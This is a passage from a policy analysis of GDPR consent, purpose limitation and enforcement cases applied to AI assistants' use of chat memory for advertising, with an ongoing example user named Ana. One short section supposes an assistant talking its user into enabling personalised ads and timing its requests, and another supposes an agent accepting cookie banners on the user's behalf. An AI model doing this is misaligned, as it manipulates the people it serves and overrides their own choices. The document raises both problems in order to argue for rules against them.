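Consent is freely given if the person has a real choice and can refuse without suffering for it. It is specific if it covers a stated purpose, and a company with several purposes should let people accept one and refuse another. To give informed consent, people must know at least who will use the data and what for. The Court of Justice added in *Orange Romania* (C-61/19) that they must be able to work out the consequences easily. Consent is unambiguous if the person makes a statement or takes a clear action. In *Planet49* (C-673/17), the Court held that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked was not enough.

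Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it. If Ana changed her mind, OpenAI would have to stop using her old chats for ads, but the ads it had already shown her would remain lawful.

Consent to use special-category data, such as information about Ana's insomnia, must be explicit, so she has to state her agreement. A general switch labelled "Personalize ads" probably wouldn't be enough, but a screen asking whether OpenAI may use information about her health to choose ads, with yes and no buttons, might be. OpenAI may need explicit consent quite often, since one health detail can bring a whole mixed summary under the special-category rules.

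### What people do when companies ask

Most of the evidence on consent in practice comes from cookie banners. In *(Un)informed Consent*, Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019) ran three experiments with more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, varying the notice's position, choices and wording. Visitors were more willing to accept tracking when they could only accept or decline than when they had to decide about each category or company. The researchers think the GDPR requires separate choices with nothing selected in advance, and they concluded that fewer than 0.1 percent of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies under those conditions.

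That figure partly reflects indifference. Many people ignore banners, and those who leave a box unticked haven't necessarily considered tracking and rejected it. But the law treats silence as refusal, so a company that needs consent has a strong reason to design the question in its own favour.

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) measured how the design of consent notices affects whether people consent. Forty participants, a small sample, saw eight common designs. Removing the refusal button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points, while adding more detailed choices to that page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the notice was a banner or blocked the whole page made no difference. The researchers also examined consent notices on popular British websites and found that only 11.8 percent met the minimum requirements they had drawn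 from European law.

Most people refused tracking when Apple, rather than the companies that wanted the data, designed the question. Since April 2021, Apple's App Tracking Transparency has required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, using a standard box that gives "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track" equal space. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry reported that about 4 percent of American users and 12 percent of users worldwide allowed tracking. A year later, another firm, AppsFlyer, put the rate at about 46 percent among people who had seen the request. The two firms counted different apps and users, so the true rate is uncertain, but both figures are below half.

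None of these people were deciding about an assistant's memory, which is harder to understand than a cookie. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 people in China, aged 19 to 27, about how they thought ChatGPT's memory worked. Some believed it lasted only for one conversation, and others thought their chats went into the model's training data. A third group described software that picks out and summarises important points, which is roughly right, and many admitted they didn't know. One participant, an AI researcher, had never used the feature, and another had switched it on but never opened the page for managing it.

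A user who misunderstands how an assistant's memory works can't meaningfully give or withhold informed consent to its use. She might agree to let a company use it for ads because she thinks memory ends with the conversation and expects the company to see only what is on the screen. Or she might refuse a feature that would have helped her because she thinks every chat trains the model.

The participants wanted more control, including a chance to approve memories, deletion after a set time and separate memories for different parts of their lives. Zhang and colleagues warn that more choices mean more work, and that people get tired of choosing. The sample was small, young and well educated, so the interviews can show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are. Older or less educated users may well understand AI memory less.

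### The dispute over consent or pay

Design matters less if refusing costs money. In November 2023, Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between consenting to personalised ads and paying for an ad-free subscription, which cost €9.99 a month on the web. The privacy group noyb, which campaigns against such offers, says that more than 99 percent of people consent when the alternative is even a small fee, though only 3 to 10 percent want companies to use their data for ads.

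In its 2023 judgment in Meta's dispute with the German competition authority, the Court of Justice said that users who refuse extra data processing must get an equivalent service without it, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Meta took this as permission to charge users who refuse.

The EDPB accepted that the judgment didn't rule out fees, but thought the passage settled only whether a company may make access to a service depend on consent. Consent must also meet the other conditions. The EDPB noted that the French and German versions use different terms for "if necessary", and concluded that a company must ask whether any fee is appropriate before deciding how much to charge.

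The EDPB found that, in most cases, a large platform that offers only these two options will not get valid consent. Someone who refuses both loses the service, and perhaps her contacts, her photos or the group where parents arrange children's activities. She can't easily switch to another platform, because her friends would have to switch too. The EDPB was especially wary of companies that attract people with a free service and start charging once they depend on it. It recommended also offering a free version without behavioural advertising, such as one with contextual ads, though it did not say that companies must always do so.

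The EDPB also feared that only people who could afford it would have privacy. But a free service needs revenue, and newspapers have long offered readers the same choice between tracking and a subscription. In *Discussing the European Commission's Meta ("pay or consent") decision with Eric Seufert*, Barczentewicz argues that the EDPB struggled to target large technology companies without harming these publishers. The EDPB's reasoning does distinguish publishers from platforms, since readers can usually find the news elsewhere, but it leaves both with little certainty about when they may offer this choice.

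The European Commission reached a firmer conclusion under the Digital Markets Act. If people refuse to let one of the largest platforms combine their data, the platform must offer them a less personalised but equivalent alternative. On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for not giving users the required option of a service that used less of their data, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*. The decision covers only March to November 2024, according to the Commission's press release, carried by the Cyprus News Agency.

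Meta has appealed. Lamb (2025), the company's legal vice president, argues in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* that the Commission ignored the 2023 judgment. But that judgment interpreted the GDPR, and legislators could require more of the largest platforms in a separate law.

Meta had meanwhile added a free option with less personalised ads in November 2024, but some of those ads interrupt people's browsing. After further talks, Meta agreed to present the choice more clearly, and the European Commission (2025) welcomed this in December as an "effective choice". The new screens appeared in January 2026, and Meta (2026) reported that from March users would not be able to dismiss them. The Commission did not close the matter, because it planned to collect evidence from Meta and others once the screens were in use, according to Thurrott's *Meta to Offer New Ad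 Preferences in the EU*.

Consumer groups think the new version still breaks the law. *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, credits Meta with removing a misleading screen that told people they were "all set" before they had reached the choice about personalisation. But people still have to choose between ads and a subscription first, and only those who choose ads learn that they can have less personalised ones. BEUC also thinks fully personalised ads are probably preselected for many users, because Meta carried over their earlier settings.

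BEUC has filed complaints against Meta, and it analysed the screens without testing how people respond to them. Its objection to the interruptions is still strong. The Digital Markets Act allows the alternative to be worse only where the drop in quality results directly from using less data, and Meta can show a user less relevant ads without stopping her video. Meta could reply that it needs to show more ads because each one earns less, but the extra ads would then result from lost revenue rather than directly from using less data.

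### OpenAI's options under the same tests

OpenAI avoids the main fault in Meta's first version, because Europeans can refuse personalised ads without paying or leaving.

| | Options without a subscription | What people lose by refusing personalised ads |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, November 2023 | Personalised ads | Free access |
| Meta, since November 2024 | Personalised or less personalised ads | Browsing without ad breaks |
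| OpenAI, August 2026 | Personalised ads, generic ads, or no ads with tighter limits | Nothing under generic ads; some messages or tools without ads |

Generic ads rely on the current chat, and the EDPB gives contextual advertising as an example of a suitable free alternative. People lose nothing by refusing personalisation as long as those who accept it don't get more messages or a better model. The $20 plan then matters less, because nobody has to buy it to keep old conversations out of ad selection.

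Clara Westbrook, a privacy lawyer, told Digiday that some users might still feel pushed towards a paid plan to avoid ads. The free version without ads partly addresses this concern, but Cornelißen (2026) points out in *ChatGPT-Werbung* that OpenAI's privacy policy doesn't specify the additional limits on that version. If Ana doesn't know whether she would lose five messages a day or fifty, she can't properly compare it with the other options.

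The message limits would cause more trouble if Ana used her right to object to generic ads. If choosing an ad from her budget conversation counts as direct marketing, OpenAI would have to stop doing it. It could move her to the version without ads, but she would then get fewer messages for exercising a legal right. A regulator might reasonably treat that as a penalty.

Generic ads also don't solve the problem of sensitive data. OpenAI would need to keep conversations about Ana's health out of ad selection or get her explicit consent. Its rule against ads near health topics helps if the software recognises those topics reliably.

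The EDPB's worry about dependence applies differently to assistants. Ana could leave ChatGPT more easily than Facebook because it is useful to her even if her friends don't use it. But the EDPB counts saved preferences and search history among the things that tie people to a service, and an assistant's memory is a much richer version of both. If Ana switched after three years, a rival would have to learn about her from the beginning, so the better an assistant's memory works, the more power the company behind it has when it asks for consent.

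OpenAI's weakest point is probably that its policy puts past chats, reactions to ads and advertisers' data in a single entry based on consent. In its 2023 judgment, the Court of Justice told the German court to check whether Facebook users could consent separately to the use of data from inside the social network and data from outside it. Ana might accept ads based on her past ad clicks but not ads based on her letter to the landlord. If OpenAI offers her a single button for everything, her consent may not be specific enough. If "past chats" includes memories, OpenAI would also have to tell her so plainly.

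In theory, then, OpenAI could get valid consent more easily than Meta could in 2023. Whether it does will depend on the screen it uses to ask people for consent.

### Problems particular to assistants

Someone who accepts cookies on a shopping site can roughly guess what the site will learn about her, but an assistant's user can't, because people tell assistants about whatever happens to them. Suppose Ana had agreed to personalised ads in January, when she used ChatGPT mainly for recipes, and her marriage ended in March. The wording she accepted, "past chats", covers what she writes about the separation, though she didn't have that in mind when she agreed. It also covers anything the software later infers, such as that she is under financial strain.

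OpenAI could ask for consent again when a sensitive subject comes up. Ana would then know exactly what she was being asked to share, but she would have to decide about advertising while writing to her landlord at four in the morning, and she might press whichever button dismissed the question.

Ana's consent also can't cover other people. The GDPR protects her husband's information too, including the separation and anything she mentions about his drinking or lost job. It exempts purely personal activities, so Ana can write about him freely, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that processes what she writes. OpenAI could argue that helping her with a letter is a legitimate interest that outweighs the small effect on him. That argument is much weaker for using his information to show an ad. To use information about his health, OpenAI would also need an exception such as his explicit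 consent, which it has no practical way to get.

Software could try to leave out sentences about other people, but a sentence like "we have separated" is about both the user and their partner. A strict regulator might therefore bar the use of much of an assistant's memory for advertising, even if the user had agreed to everything. The problem also arises outside conversations. OpenAI lets users upload their phone's address book, which includes people who don't use its services, and relies on its contract with the user and legitimate interests instead of asking those people.

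An assistant could also talk its user into consenting. While helping Ana with her budget, it might say that it could find her a cheaper loan if she turned on personalised ads. If she hesitated, it could answer her particular worry, which a cookie banner can't do, and if she refused, it could wait for a better moment. In the e-book experiment, a chatbot told to persuade people strongly influenced which product they chose. The effect might be smaller or larger for privacy settings, since changing one is a different decision from choosing a product.

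The suggestion about the loan might be true, so it is hard to prohibit as deception. A simpler rule would require the company to ask for consent on a separate screen, with the same wording for everyone, and bar the assistant from raising the subject. The assistant could still answer if Ana asked what the setting did. This rule would burden honest companies very little.

Agents create the reverse problem. If Ana sends an agent to book a hotel, it may click "accept" on a cookie banner only because the banner is in the way. That click hardly seems a clear sign of what she wanted, and the website's operator may not know that a program made it.

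### Better questions, and fewer of them

Companies could ask for consent to each use separately. Ana might allow the assistant to remember her debts for later advice and allow training on them, but refuse their use for ads. Separate requests would make her consent more specific. The banner experiment suggests they would also lower acceptance rates, so companies may resist them.

Zhang and colleagues suggest going further and keeping each new memory pending until the user approves, edits or rejects it. In the donated ChatGPT files, people who had any memories had about 32 on average. Most people could manage that many decisions over several months. But background summaries change constantly, and users who were asked about every revision would soon learn to approve everything. It is more practical to ask them about each purpose than about each fact.

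Consent could also expire. If Ana's agreement from January lapsed after a year, she could decide again, knowing what she had since told the assistant. But each renewal would give the company another chance to wear down people who said no. A law could avoid this by letting only agreements expire, not refusals. The Digital Markets Act has a rule of this kind, which stops the largest platforms from asking again for the same purpose within a year of a refusal.

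A browser-level signal would let people answer once for every service. California already requires many businesses to honour such signals, and from January 2027 browsers there must offer one. EU governments rejected a similar plan in their position on the Digital Omnibus. But California's signal covers the sale of data and its sharing for ads across different businesses, so it wouldn't stop OpenAI from using its own records of Ana's chats to choose an ad. Many people also use assistants through apps, not browsers.

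In 2012 Microsoft turned on an earlier signal, Do Not Track, by default in a new version of its browser. Advertisers said the signal no longer expressed users' own choices and declined to honour it. An assistant signal would need legal force, and legislators would have to specify whether a device's default setting counts as the user's decision.

### Whether adults should be able to agree

Users cannot consent their way out of a non-waivable ban, such as the advertising clause in the People-First bill. Article 9 of the GDPR also allows EU or national law to provide that a person's consent cannot lift the ban on using special-category data. Legislators could therefore prohibit ads based on health information even for people who would agree to them.

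The obvious objection to such a ban is that it takes a decision away from adults who are able to make it. The law lets Ana consent to surgery and borrow money at a high interest rate. She may understand how ChatGPT chooses ads and prefer a relevant one, particularly if it offers her a cheaper loan. She may also accept personalised ads in exchange for more messages because she can't afford $20 a month. Telling her that privacy should not be a luxury is little comfort if the law removes her only alternative to paying.

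Evidence that people click carelessly also doesn't justify a ban by itself. If people agree because the refuse button is hidden, legislators can require companies to show it. A sizeable minority of iPhone users still allow tracking when they see a fairly even-handed question. Some of them surely don't care, but others have made a deliberate choice, and a ban would override it.

Supporters of a ban can answer that the law often doesn't let people sign away protection when the other side writes the terms. A worker can't agree to less than the minimum wage, partly because employers would otherwise ask everyone to. This comparison is more convincing when the likely harm is serious, as with predatory loans, than when it is minor, as with an ad for suitcases.

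Supporters of a mandatory limit have a better argument when they point to people who never consented. Ana's right to decide about her own life doesn't let her consent for her husband, whose drinking she has mentioned, or for a stranger whom a company targets using a model trained on her conversations. But this argument supports a narrower rule, which would keep other people's information out of ad selection and restrict the training of advertising models, while leaving Ana free to share information about her own debts.

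Legislators could also prohibit companies from asking for consent. Personalised ads based on memory would stay off unless Ana went to her settings and turned them on, and the company couldn't use a pop-up or the assistant to suggest it. People who wanted such ads could have them, and nobody would agree by accident. Companies would probably lose almost as much revenue as under a ban, because so few people would look for the setting.

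## How purpose limitation has been enforced

Rules on compatible use and consent protect Ana only if companies expect someone to enforce them. Regulators have punished several companies for using private information to sell advertising, but they have rarely relied on purpose limitation, and most of the cases took years.

### Twitter's security phone numbers

The clearest case of repurposing is a US one involving Twitter. In 2013 the company began asking users for a phone number or email address to secure their accounts, for example to reset a password or log in with a code. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), more than 140 million people gave one between 2014 and 2019. Twitter did not tell them it would also use these details for advertising. Advertisers supplied contact details of people they wanted to reach, sometimes bought from data brokers, and Twitter matched these with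 the details it had collected for security. EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022) names the products as Tailored Audiences and Partner Audiences.

The practice ran until September 2019, according to The Record's *Twitter fined $150 million by FTC for alleged privacy violations*, and Twitter disclosed it that year. In May 2022, nine years after it started asking for the numbers, Twitter settled the case for $150 million, or about $1.07 for each person affected. The order also banned Twitter from profiting from the data and required it to tell users what it had done.

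The United States has no general purpose limitation rule, so the FTC accused Twitter of deceiving people. Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Agrees to Pay $150 Million to Settle FTC Data Probe* (2022) explains that the FTC cannot fine a company for a first violation. The FTC could fine Twitter because a 2011 order, issued after two data breaches, already prohibited the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices.

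One charge did involve purpose. Twitter had joined the Privacy Shield, a voluntary scheme for transferring data from Europe to the United States. The scheme's principles included purpose limitation, and a company that joined and then broke them had made a false promise.

OpenAI now matches advertisers' customer lists with its users much as Twitter did. But the FTC brought its case against Twitter because the company had told users it was collecting their phone numbers for security. If Twitter had mentioned advertising on the same screen, the FTC's case would have been much weaker.

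### Health details at BetterHelp and GoodRx

A 2023 case concerned information closer to what people tell an assistant. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, asked new customers whether they had experienced depression or suicidal thoughts and whether they took medication. It promised to use their health data only for limited purposes such as counselling. According to the FTC, it then gave email addresses, IP addresses and questionnaire information to Facebook, Snapchat, Pinterest and the advertising company Criteo. The FTC said it also told Facebook which customers had been in therapy before, so that Facebook could find similar people and show them ads for BetterHelp.

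An email address becomes private medical information when it appears on a list of people who have sought therapy. BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million in customer refunds.

GoodRx, which offers discounts on prescription drugs, had promised never to share health information with advertisers. In 2019 it compiled lists of people who had bought particular medicines, such as drugs for high blood pressure, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook to target them with health ads. It paid a $1.5 million penalty, less than its average daily revenue in 2022. The FTC could seek that penalty because GoodRx had broken a separate rule that required it to tell people about unauthorised disclosures of their health data. Journalists had reported on both companies' data sharing in early 2020, three years before the settlements.

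The orders were strict, although the payments were small. Each order bans the company it covers from sharing health data with others for advertising, and customers cannot waive the ban by consenting. But the advertising bans cover only disclosure, so a similar order would not stop OpenAI from using information about Ana's insomnia to choose an ad itself.

### Meta's three legal bases

In Europe, the longest dispute over advertising has been about the legal basis for it. The privacy group noyb filed complaints about Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR took effect. Meta had just rewritten its terms to make personalised ads part of the service it owed its users. It argued that it therefore needed their data to perform a contract and did not have to ask for consent.

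Ireland's Data Protection Commission handled the complaints because Meta has its European headquarters in Dublin. It initially accepted that a contract could justify the ads. Other countries' authorities disagreed, and the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish regulator in December 2022. On 4 January 2023, the Irish regulator announced fines of €210 million for Facebook and €180 million for Instagram. The fines totalled little more than a day of Meta's revenue, but Meta also had to find another legal basis for the ads.

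Meta chose legitimate interests as its legal basis under the GDPR in April 2023. Three months later, the Court of Justice largely ruled out that basis in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21). The case began in 2019, when the German competition authority ordered Facebook to stop combining people's data from Instagram, WhatsApp and other websites without their consent. Meta challenged the order, and a German court asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the GDPR.

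The Court held that a contract justifies only processing that is objectively indispensable to the service. A personalised feed may be useful, but Meta could offer a social network without one. On legitimate interests, it held that people cannot reasonably expect a social network to use their data for personalised ads without their consent, even if the network is free.

Norway's regulator then temporarily banned Meta from relying on either basis for behavioural ads and fined it a million kroner (about €90,000) a day for ignoring the ban. In October 2023 the European board extended the ban to the whole European Economic Area. In November, almost five and a half years after noyb filed its complaints, Meta moved to consent and began offering users its disputed choice between agreeing to the ads and paying to avoid them.

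The Court rejected, in Facebook's case, an argument companies often make, that people should expect a free service to use their data for ads. It is hard to see why that expectation would be more reasonable in a conversation with an assistant about rent arrears. The judgment may be one reason OpenAI asks Europeans for consent before it uses past chats for ads. The Court has not ruled on ads based only on the current chat.

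LinkedIn relied on all three bases to analyse its members' behaviour and target ads at them. The French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net complained about this in 2018, and in October 2024 the Irish regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million. The regulator found that members had not freely given informed and specific consent, that the contract did not require the processing, and that members' rights outweighed LinkedIn's interests.

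### The Italian cases against chatbots

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. In April 2025, it fined Luka €5 million after finding that the company had not identified a valid legal basis for processing people's data, had an inadequate privacy notice and did not check users' ages. It also opened a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model.

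The authority also blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, shortly after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI restored the service in Italy about four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer notices and a way to object to training. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine, mainly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying a legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and the Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

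The emergency orders probably changed more than the fines did. An order can take effect within days, and a company that loses access to a country has a strong reason to negotiate.

### How often purpose itself decided the case

The table lists these cases by the purpose for which people gave the information.

| Company | Given for | Also used for | Main legal ground | Penalty | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
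| Twitter | Account security | Targeted ads | Deception and breach of an earlier order | $150 million | Practice began 2013, settled 2022 |
| BetterHelp | Counselling | Ads on other platforms | Deception and unfairness | $7.8 million | Exposed 2020, settled 2023 |
| GoodRx | Cheaper prescriptions | Ads on other platforms | Deception, unfairness and failure to report a breach | $1.5 million | Exposed 2020, settled 2023 |
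| Meta | Social networking | Personalised ads | No valid legal basis, lack of transparency | €390 million | Complaints 2018, fines 2023 |
| LinkedIn | Professional networking | Personalised ads | No valid legal basis, unfairness, lack of transparency | €310 million | Complaint 2018, fine 2024 |
| Replika | Companionship | Model development | No valid legal basis, poor notice, no age check | €5 million | Blocked 2023, fine 2025 |
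| OpenAI | Conversations, and material posted online | Model training | No legal basis identified, lack of transparency | €15 million, annulled | Blocked 2023, fine 2024 |

None of the European fines in the table was based on the purpose rule in Article 5(1)(b). In the Meta case, the Italian authority also asked for a finding on purpose limitation, but the European board did not require one.

Some enforcement decisions rest on purpose limitation, though the examples are scattered. In 2019, Belgium's regulator fined a mayor €2,000 for sending election messages to residents who had emailed him about a property matter. In the dispute that led to the *Digi* ruling, Hungary's regulator had fined the company 100 million forints (roughly €285,000), partly for keeping its test database after the purpose had ended. Italy's regulator fined Clearview AI €20 million in 2022, partly for turning photos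 people had posted online into a facial recognition database. Clearview denied that European law applied to it.

There is no reliable count of decisions enforcing purpose limitation. The best-known public tracker of GDPR fines, run by the law firm CMS, groups purpose limitation with the regulation's other general principles in a single category.

Regulators have practical reasons to prefer grounds other than purpose limitation. A company must name a legal basis for each purpose, and a regulator can test whether that basis holds. To show that a use is incompatible with the original purpose, the regulator has to weigh several factors, and it may lose if the company listed advertising as a purpose from the start, as Meta had. A decision on legal basis can also achieve the same result. Once Meta could no longer rely on contract, and then on legitimate interests, as its legal basis, it needed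 people's consent to use their data for personalised ads.

Because there have been few cases, supporters of a purpose limit for assistants cannot point to a strong enforcement record, though this does not prove that the purpose rule is useless. The large European advertising fines are better evidence for requiring valid consent than for limiting purpose.

### The complaint about Google's internal data use

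In March 2020, Johnny Ryan, then at the browser company Brave, filed a complaint asking the Irish regulator to apply the purpose rule to Google as a whole. He had spent months asking Google to list everything it did with his data. He compiled hundreds of purposes, many of them very vague, from Google's documents for users, developers and business customers, and accused the company of running an "internal data free-for-all". He continued the campaign after joining the Irish Council for Civil Liberties later that year.

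Ryan argued that enforcing purpose limitation would have much the same effect as separating Google's businesses. People could let Google Maps use their location for directions without letting Google's advertising business use it. Under the same principle, Ana could let Gemini read her Gmail without letting Google use her emails to choose ads.

More than six years later, the complaint does not appear to have led to a public decision. A regulator pursuing it would have to investigate how data move among dozens of products, and Google could argue that many of them serve closely related purposes. The problem would be even harder with an assistant, because a single assistant can do what all those products do.

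### Attempts to stop advertising based on chats

On 30 October 2025, before Meta began using AI chatbot data, 36 organisations asked the US FTC to suspend the policy, according to EPIC's *Advocates Urge FTC to Halt Meta’s Plan to Use AI Chatbot Data* (2025). They argued that the policy was unfair and deceptive and that the FTC should enforce its existing orders against Meta. They also wanted Meta to disclose its risk assessments, and asked the FTC to complete a change to its 2020 order that would stop Meta from making money from minors' data.

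In December, Meta went ahead with using conversations with Meta AI to target ads on Facebook and Instagram. Zoltan (2026), in *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*, reports that it was still doing so a year later. The FTC may have made enquiries, since it does not usually announce investigations, but it did not stop the policy.

The request was weaker than the Twitter case in one respect, because Twitter had concealed what it did, whereas Meta announced its policy more than two months in advance and notified users. The FTC could still call the policy unfair, but it would have to show that the policy caused or was likely to cause substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. Meta would reply that people could avoid any injury by not using Meta AI.

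An older case offers a better argument about conversations from before a company changed its policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading courses, had promised not to share customers' information. It then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out details it had already collected. In 2004 the FTC treated this as unfair, and Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. The principle resembles purpose limitation because it holds a company to what it told people when it collected their data.

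OpenAI may be more exposed to this argument than Meta. In an April 2023 post about AI safety, it said it did not use data for advertising or building profiles of people. If it now uses an American's conversations from that time to choose ads, that person could say it has broken its word. OpenAI could answer that it was describing its practice at the time and had promised nothing about the future.

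No regulator appears to have decided a case about using chats to choose ads. The lawsuits filed so far instead concern trackers on AI companies' sites, which allegedly passed information about conversations to other firms. On 31 March 2026, a user sued Perplexity, an AI search company, along with Meta and Google in a proposed class action. Three days later, Perplexity stopped sending the web addresses of conversations to Meta. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) describes this case and similar complaints against OpenAI.

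### Why Meta left out Europe and South Korea

The best sign that enforcement deters companies is that Meta chose not to apply its policy in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, even though it earns money from better targeting and had already built the system.

Meta has recently faced legal action over its use of personal data in the EU, Britain and South Korea. The EU fined it and forced it to ask users for consent. In Britain, the campaigner Tanya O'Carroll sued to make Facebook stop using her data for targeted ads, and Meta settled in March 2025 by agreeing to stop. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Meta about 31 billion won in 2022 for collecting data about people's activity outside its platforms to target ads without proper consent, and another 21.6 billion won in 2024 over sensitive data such as religious and political views.

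But the pattern does not show that purpose limitation deterred Meta. Brazil and Japan also have purpose-limitation rules, and Meta did not exempt them at launch. The exempted places have stronger records of requiring consent for targeted advertising. In the EU, Meta also had to consider the Digital Markets Act's limits on combining data and the Digital Services Act's ban on using sensitive data for ads. Or Meta may simply have wanted more time to prepare for a complicated region. Still, OpenAI, which has a different business from Meta's, also held back in Europe, where it introduced ads without personalisation.

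### Trackers that stay on after a refusal

Regulators can find an advertising policy more easily than code on a web page, because the company has to announce the policy. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), the IMDEA study of chatbot trackers, tested the websites of nine assistants and the Android apps of eight.

The researchers ran the tests in Spain in May 2026. According to Rijo, they recorded the network traffic while holding conversations as a person asking about a medical condition. They repeated this with each response to the cookie banner (ignoring it, rejecting optional cookies and accepting everything) and compared guest, free and paid accounts. They also examined the apps' code. They found 124 outside domains belonging to 44 organisations, and classed 34 of these as advertising and tracking services.

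The most quoted result, that 81 percent of third-party services stayed active after a refusal, sounds worse than it is. Of the 34 services, 26 appeared on websites, so the figure probably means that 21 of those 26 still appeared somewhere after the researchers rejected cookies. A tracker that disappeared from all but one site might still count. The 34 also include OneTrust, a company that supplies cookie banners and presumably has to run to record a refusal. The researchers counted Google's, Microsoft's and Meta's own analytics as third parties even on those companies' assistants. They analysed each combination of settings once, after trial runs had given consistent results, and one researcher classified the domains by hand.

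Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that trackers at four of nine AI assistants continued to collect data after a refusal. Five websites sent conversation links to trackers, three of them without consent to cookies. Paying for a subscription made no clear difference.

What a refusal achieved depended on the company. MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026) goes through the results one service at a time:

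- **Grok.** With cookies accepted, a conversation's link and title went to seven trackers, including Meta's and TikTok's. Refusing stopped this on the website.
- **Claude.** Refusing stopped Anthropic from forwarding users' actions to 11 advertising platforms. The conversation link and the user's email address still went to Intercom, which runs the customer support window, because Anthropic classes it as necessary.
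- **Perplexity.** Conversation links and email addresses went to Datadog, a performance monitoring company, even after a refusal.
- **Le Chat.** Mistral's assistant sent the link, title and email address to Intercom, and users had no way to refuse.

Intercom and Datadog sell software tools, not advertising. A company can reasonably want to know who is asking for support, but it is hard to see why it needs a record of every conversation a user opens without asking for support. The word "necessary" gives companies some of the same freedom as a broadly stated purpose, because they are the first to decide what counts as necessary.

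The links also vary in importance. A link to one of Ana's Claude conversations would not normally let an outsider read it. Grok's links were public by default, and when the researchers planted test links inside Grok conversations, visitors from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries opened them. Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* notes that the researchers have no evidence that the tracking companies read anyone's chats. In *LeakyLM*, the blogger ndurner criticized the team's preliminary report in May, arguing that only Grok and some Perplexity settings exposed links that might give access to a conversation.

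That criticism is fair about links but less fair about titles. An assistant titles a conversation so that the user can find it again, and when the researchers asked about early signs of Parkinson's disease, the title named the disease. If an advertising company receives that title with an identifier, it learns something about the person's health without opening the chat, and a title written to help the user becomes advertising data.

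The researchers' results also changed between reports. Their preliminary report, LeakyLM, found that ChatGPT sent titles to Google Analytics for logged-in free users regardless of their cookie choices. The full study lists only Grok, Gemini and Le Chat as sending titles from their websites. In the earlier tests, Grok had also connected to Google Analytics even when users refused cookies. The companies may have fixed these problems, or the tests may have differed.

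Other measurements support the general finding. Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbot sites from the United States, also in May, and found that 21 sent titles to trackers and nine sent users' exact words. They accepted all cookies, so their results do not show whether refusing them helps. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found outside companies' code on 17 of the 20 most popular chatbots. It found no conversation content or identities reaching outsiders from private chats, so companies can evidently run these services with much less tracking.

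The IMDEA team reported its findings to data protection authorities in the EU and Britain on 13 April 2026. Cornelißen writes that Spain's authority cited the work in May and asked that the European board discuss it at a meeting on 6 June. The board has not announced a result. xAI had not replied to the researchers by September, when Grok's links were still public.

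## Whether a purpose limit can be built into memory and checked

Purpose limits would be easier to enforce if companies built them into their software, because a regulator could then test the software as well as read the privacy policy. There are two basic designs. In the first, each memory has a label listing its permitted uses, and ordinary software checks the label before releasing the memory. In the second, the language model receives all of a user's memories, and the company instructs it to use only the appropriate ones.

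### Labels that control access

The first design is older than AI assistants. In *Hippocratic Databases* (2002), Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues at IBM proposed that a database should store the purpose of personal information next to the information and run only queries that fit that purpose. They took the name from the Hippocratic Oath, in which doctors promise confidentiality.

Their example is an online bookshop. Bob, a customer, lets the shop use his orders to recommend books, but not to publish lists of what sells in his area. The shipping program can read his address but not his card number, and each purpose has its own time limit. The database also keeps an audit trail, because Agrawal and colleagues thought customers should be able to check that a company was following the rules.

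Byun, Bertino and Li (2004), in *Purpose Based Access Control for Privacy Protection in Relational Database Systems*, turned this idea into a precise rule. They arranged purposes in a tree, so that "advertising" might branch into "loan ads" and "mattress ads". Each piece of data has a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. A program that wants the data must have a purpose too, and the software releases the data only if

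purpose ∈ A\* and purpose ∉ P\*

A\* contains the allowed purposes and everything below them in the tree. P\* contains the prohibited purposes and everything below or above them. Because P\* extends upwards, a program can't get around a ban by giving a vaguer purpose. If Ana's debts are off limits for loan ads, a program can't obtain them for "advertising" in general. But the company draws the tree, and it could put "suggesting financial products" under "helping the user".

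Suppose Ana's assistant worked this way. When she apologises for being muddled, it saves a note that she has insomnia, with a label that allows the note to be used for helping her but not for advertising. Later, when she plans a weekend away, the assistant requests memories for helping her, receives the note and suggests a quiet room. Ad software that requests memories for advertising doesn't receive the note. If the label allowed only "shortening the letter", the assistant wouldn't receive it either, and Ana wouldn't get the hotel suggestion. The software can enforce a label, but someone still has to decide how broad it should be.

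Researchers are now adapting such checks to AI. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) gives a rule that an agent can read a stored item only if it passes separate tests of sensitivity, access rights, scope and purpose. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) labels each stored claim with what it commits people to, what its source has the authority to establish and where it applies. The software checks these labels before it ranks memories by relevance, so a memory can't be used just because it closely matches the request.

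### Inferences that lose their labels

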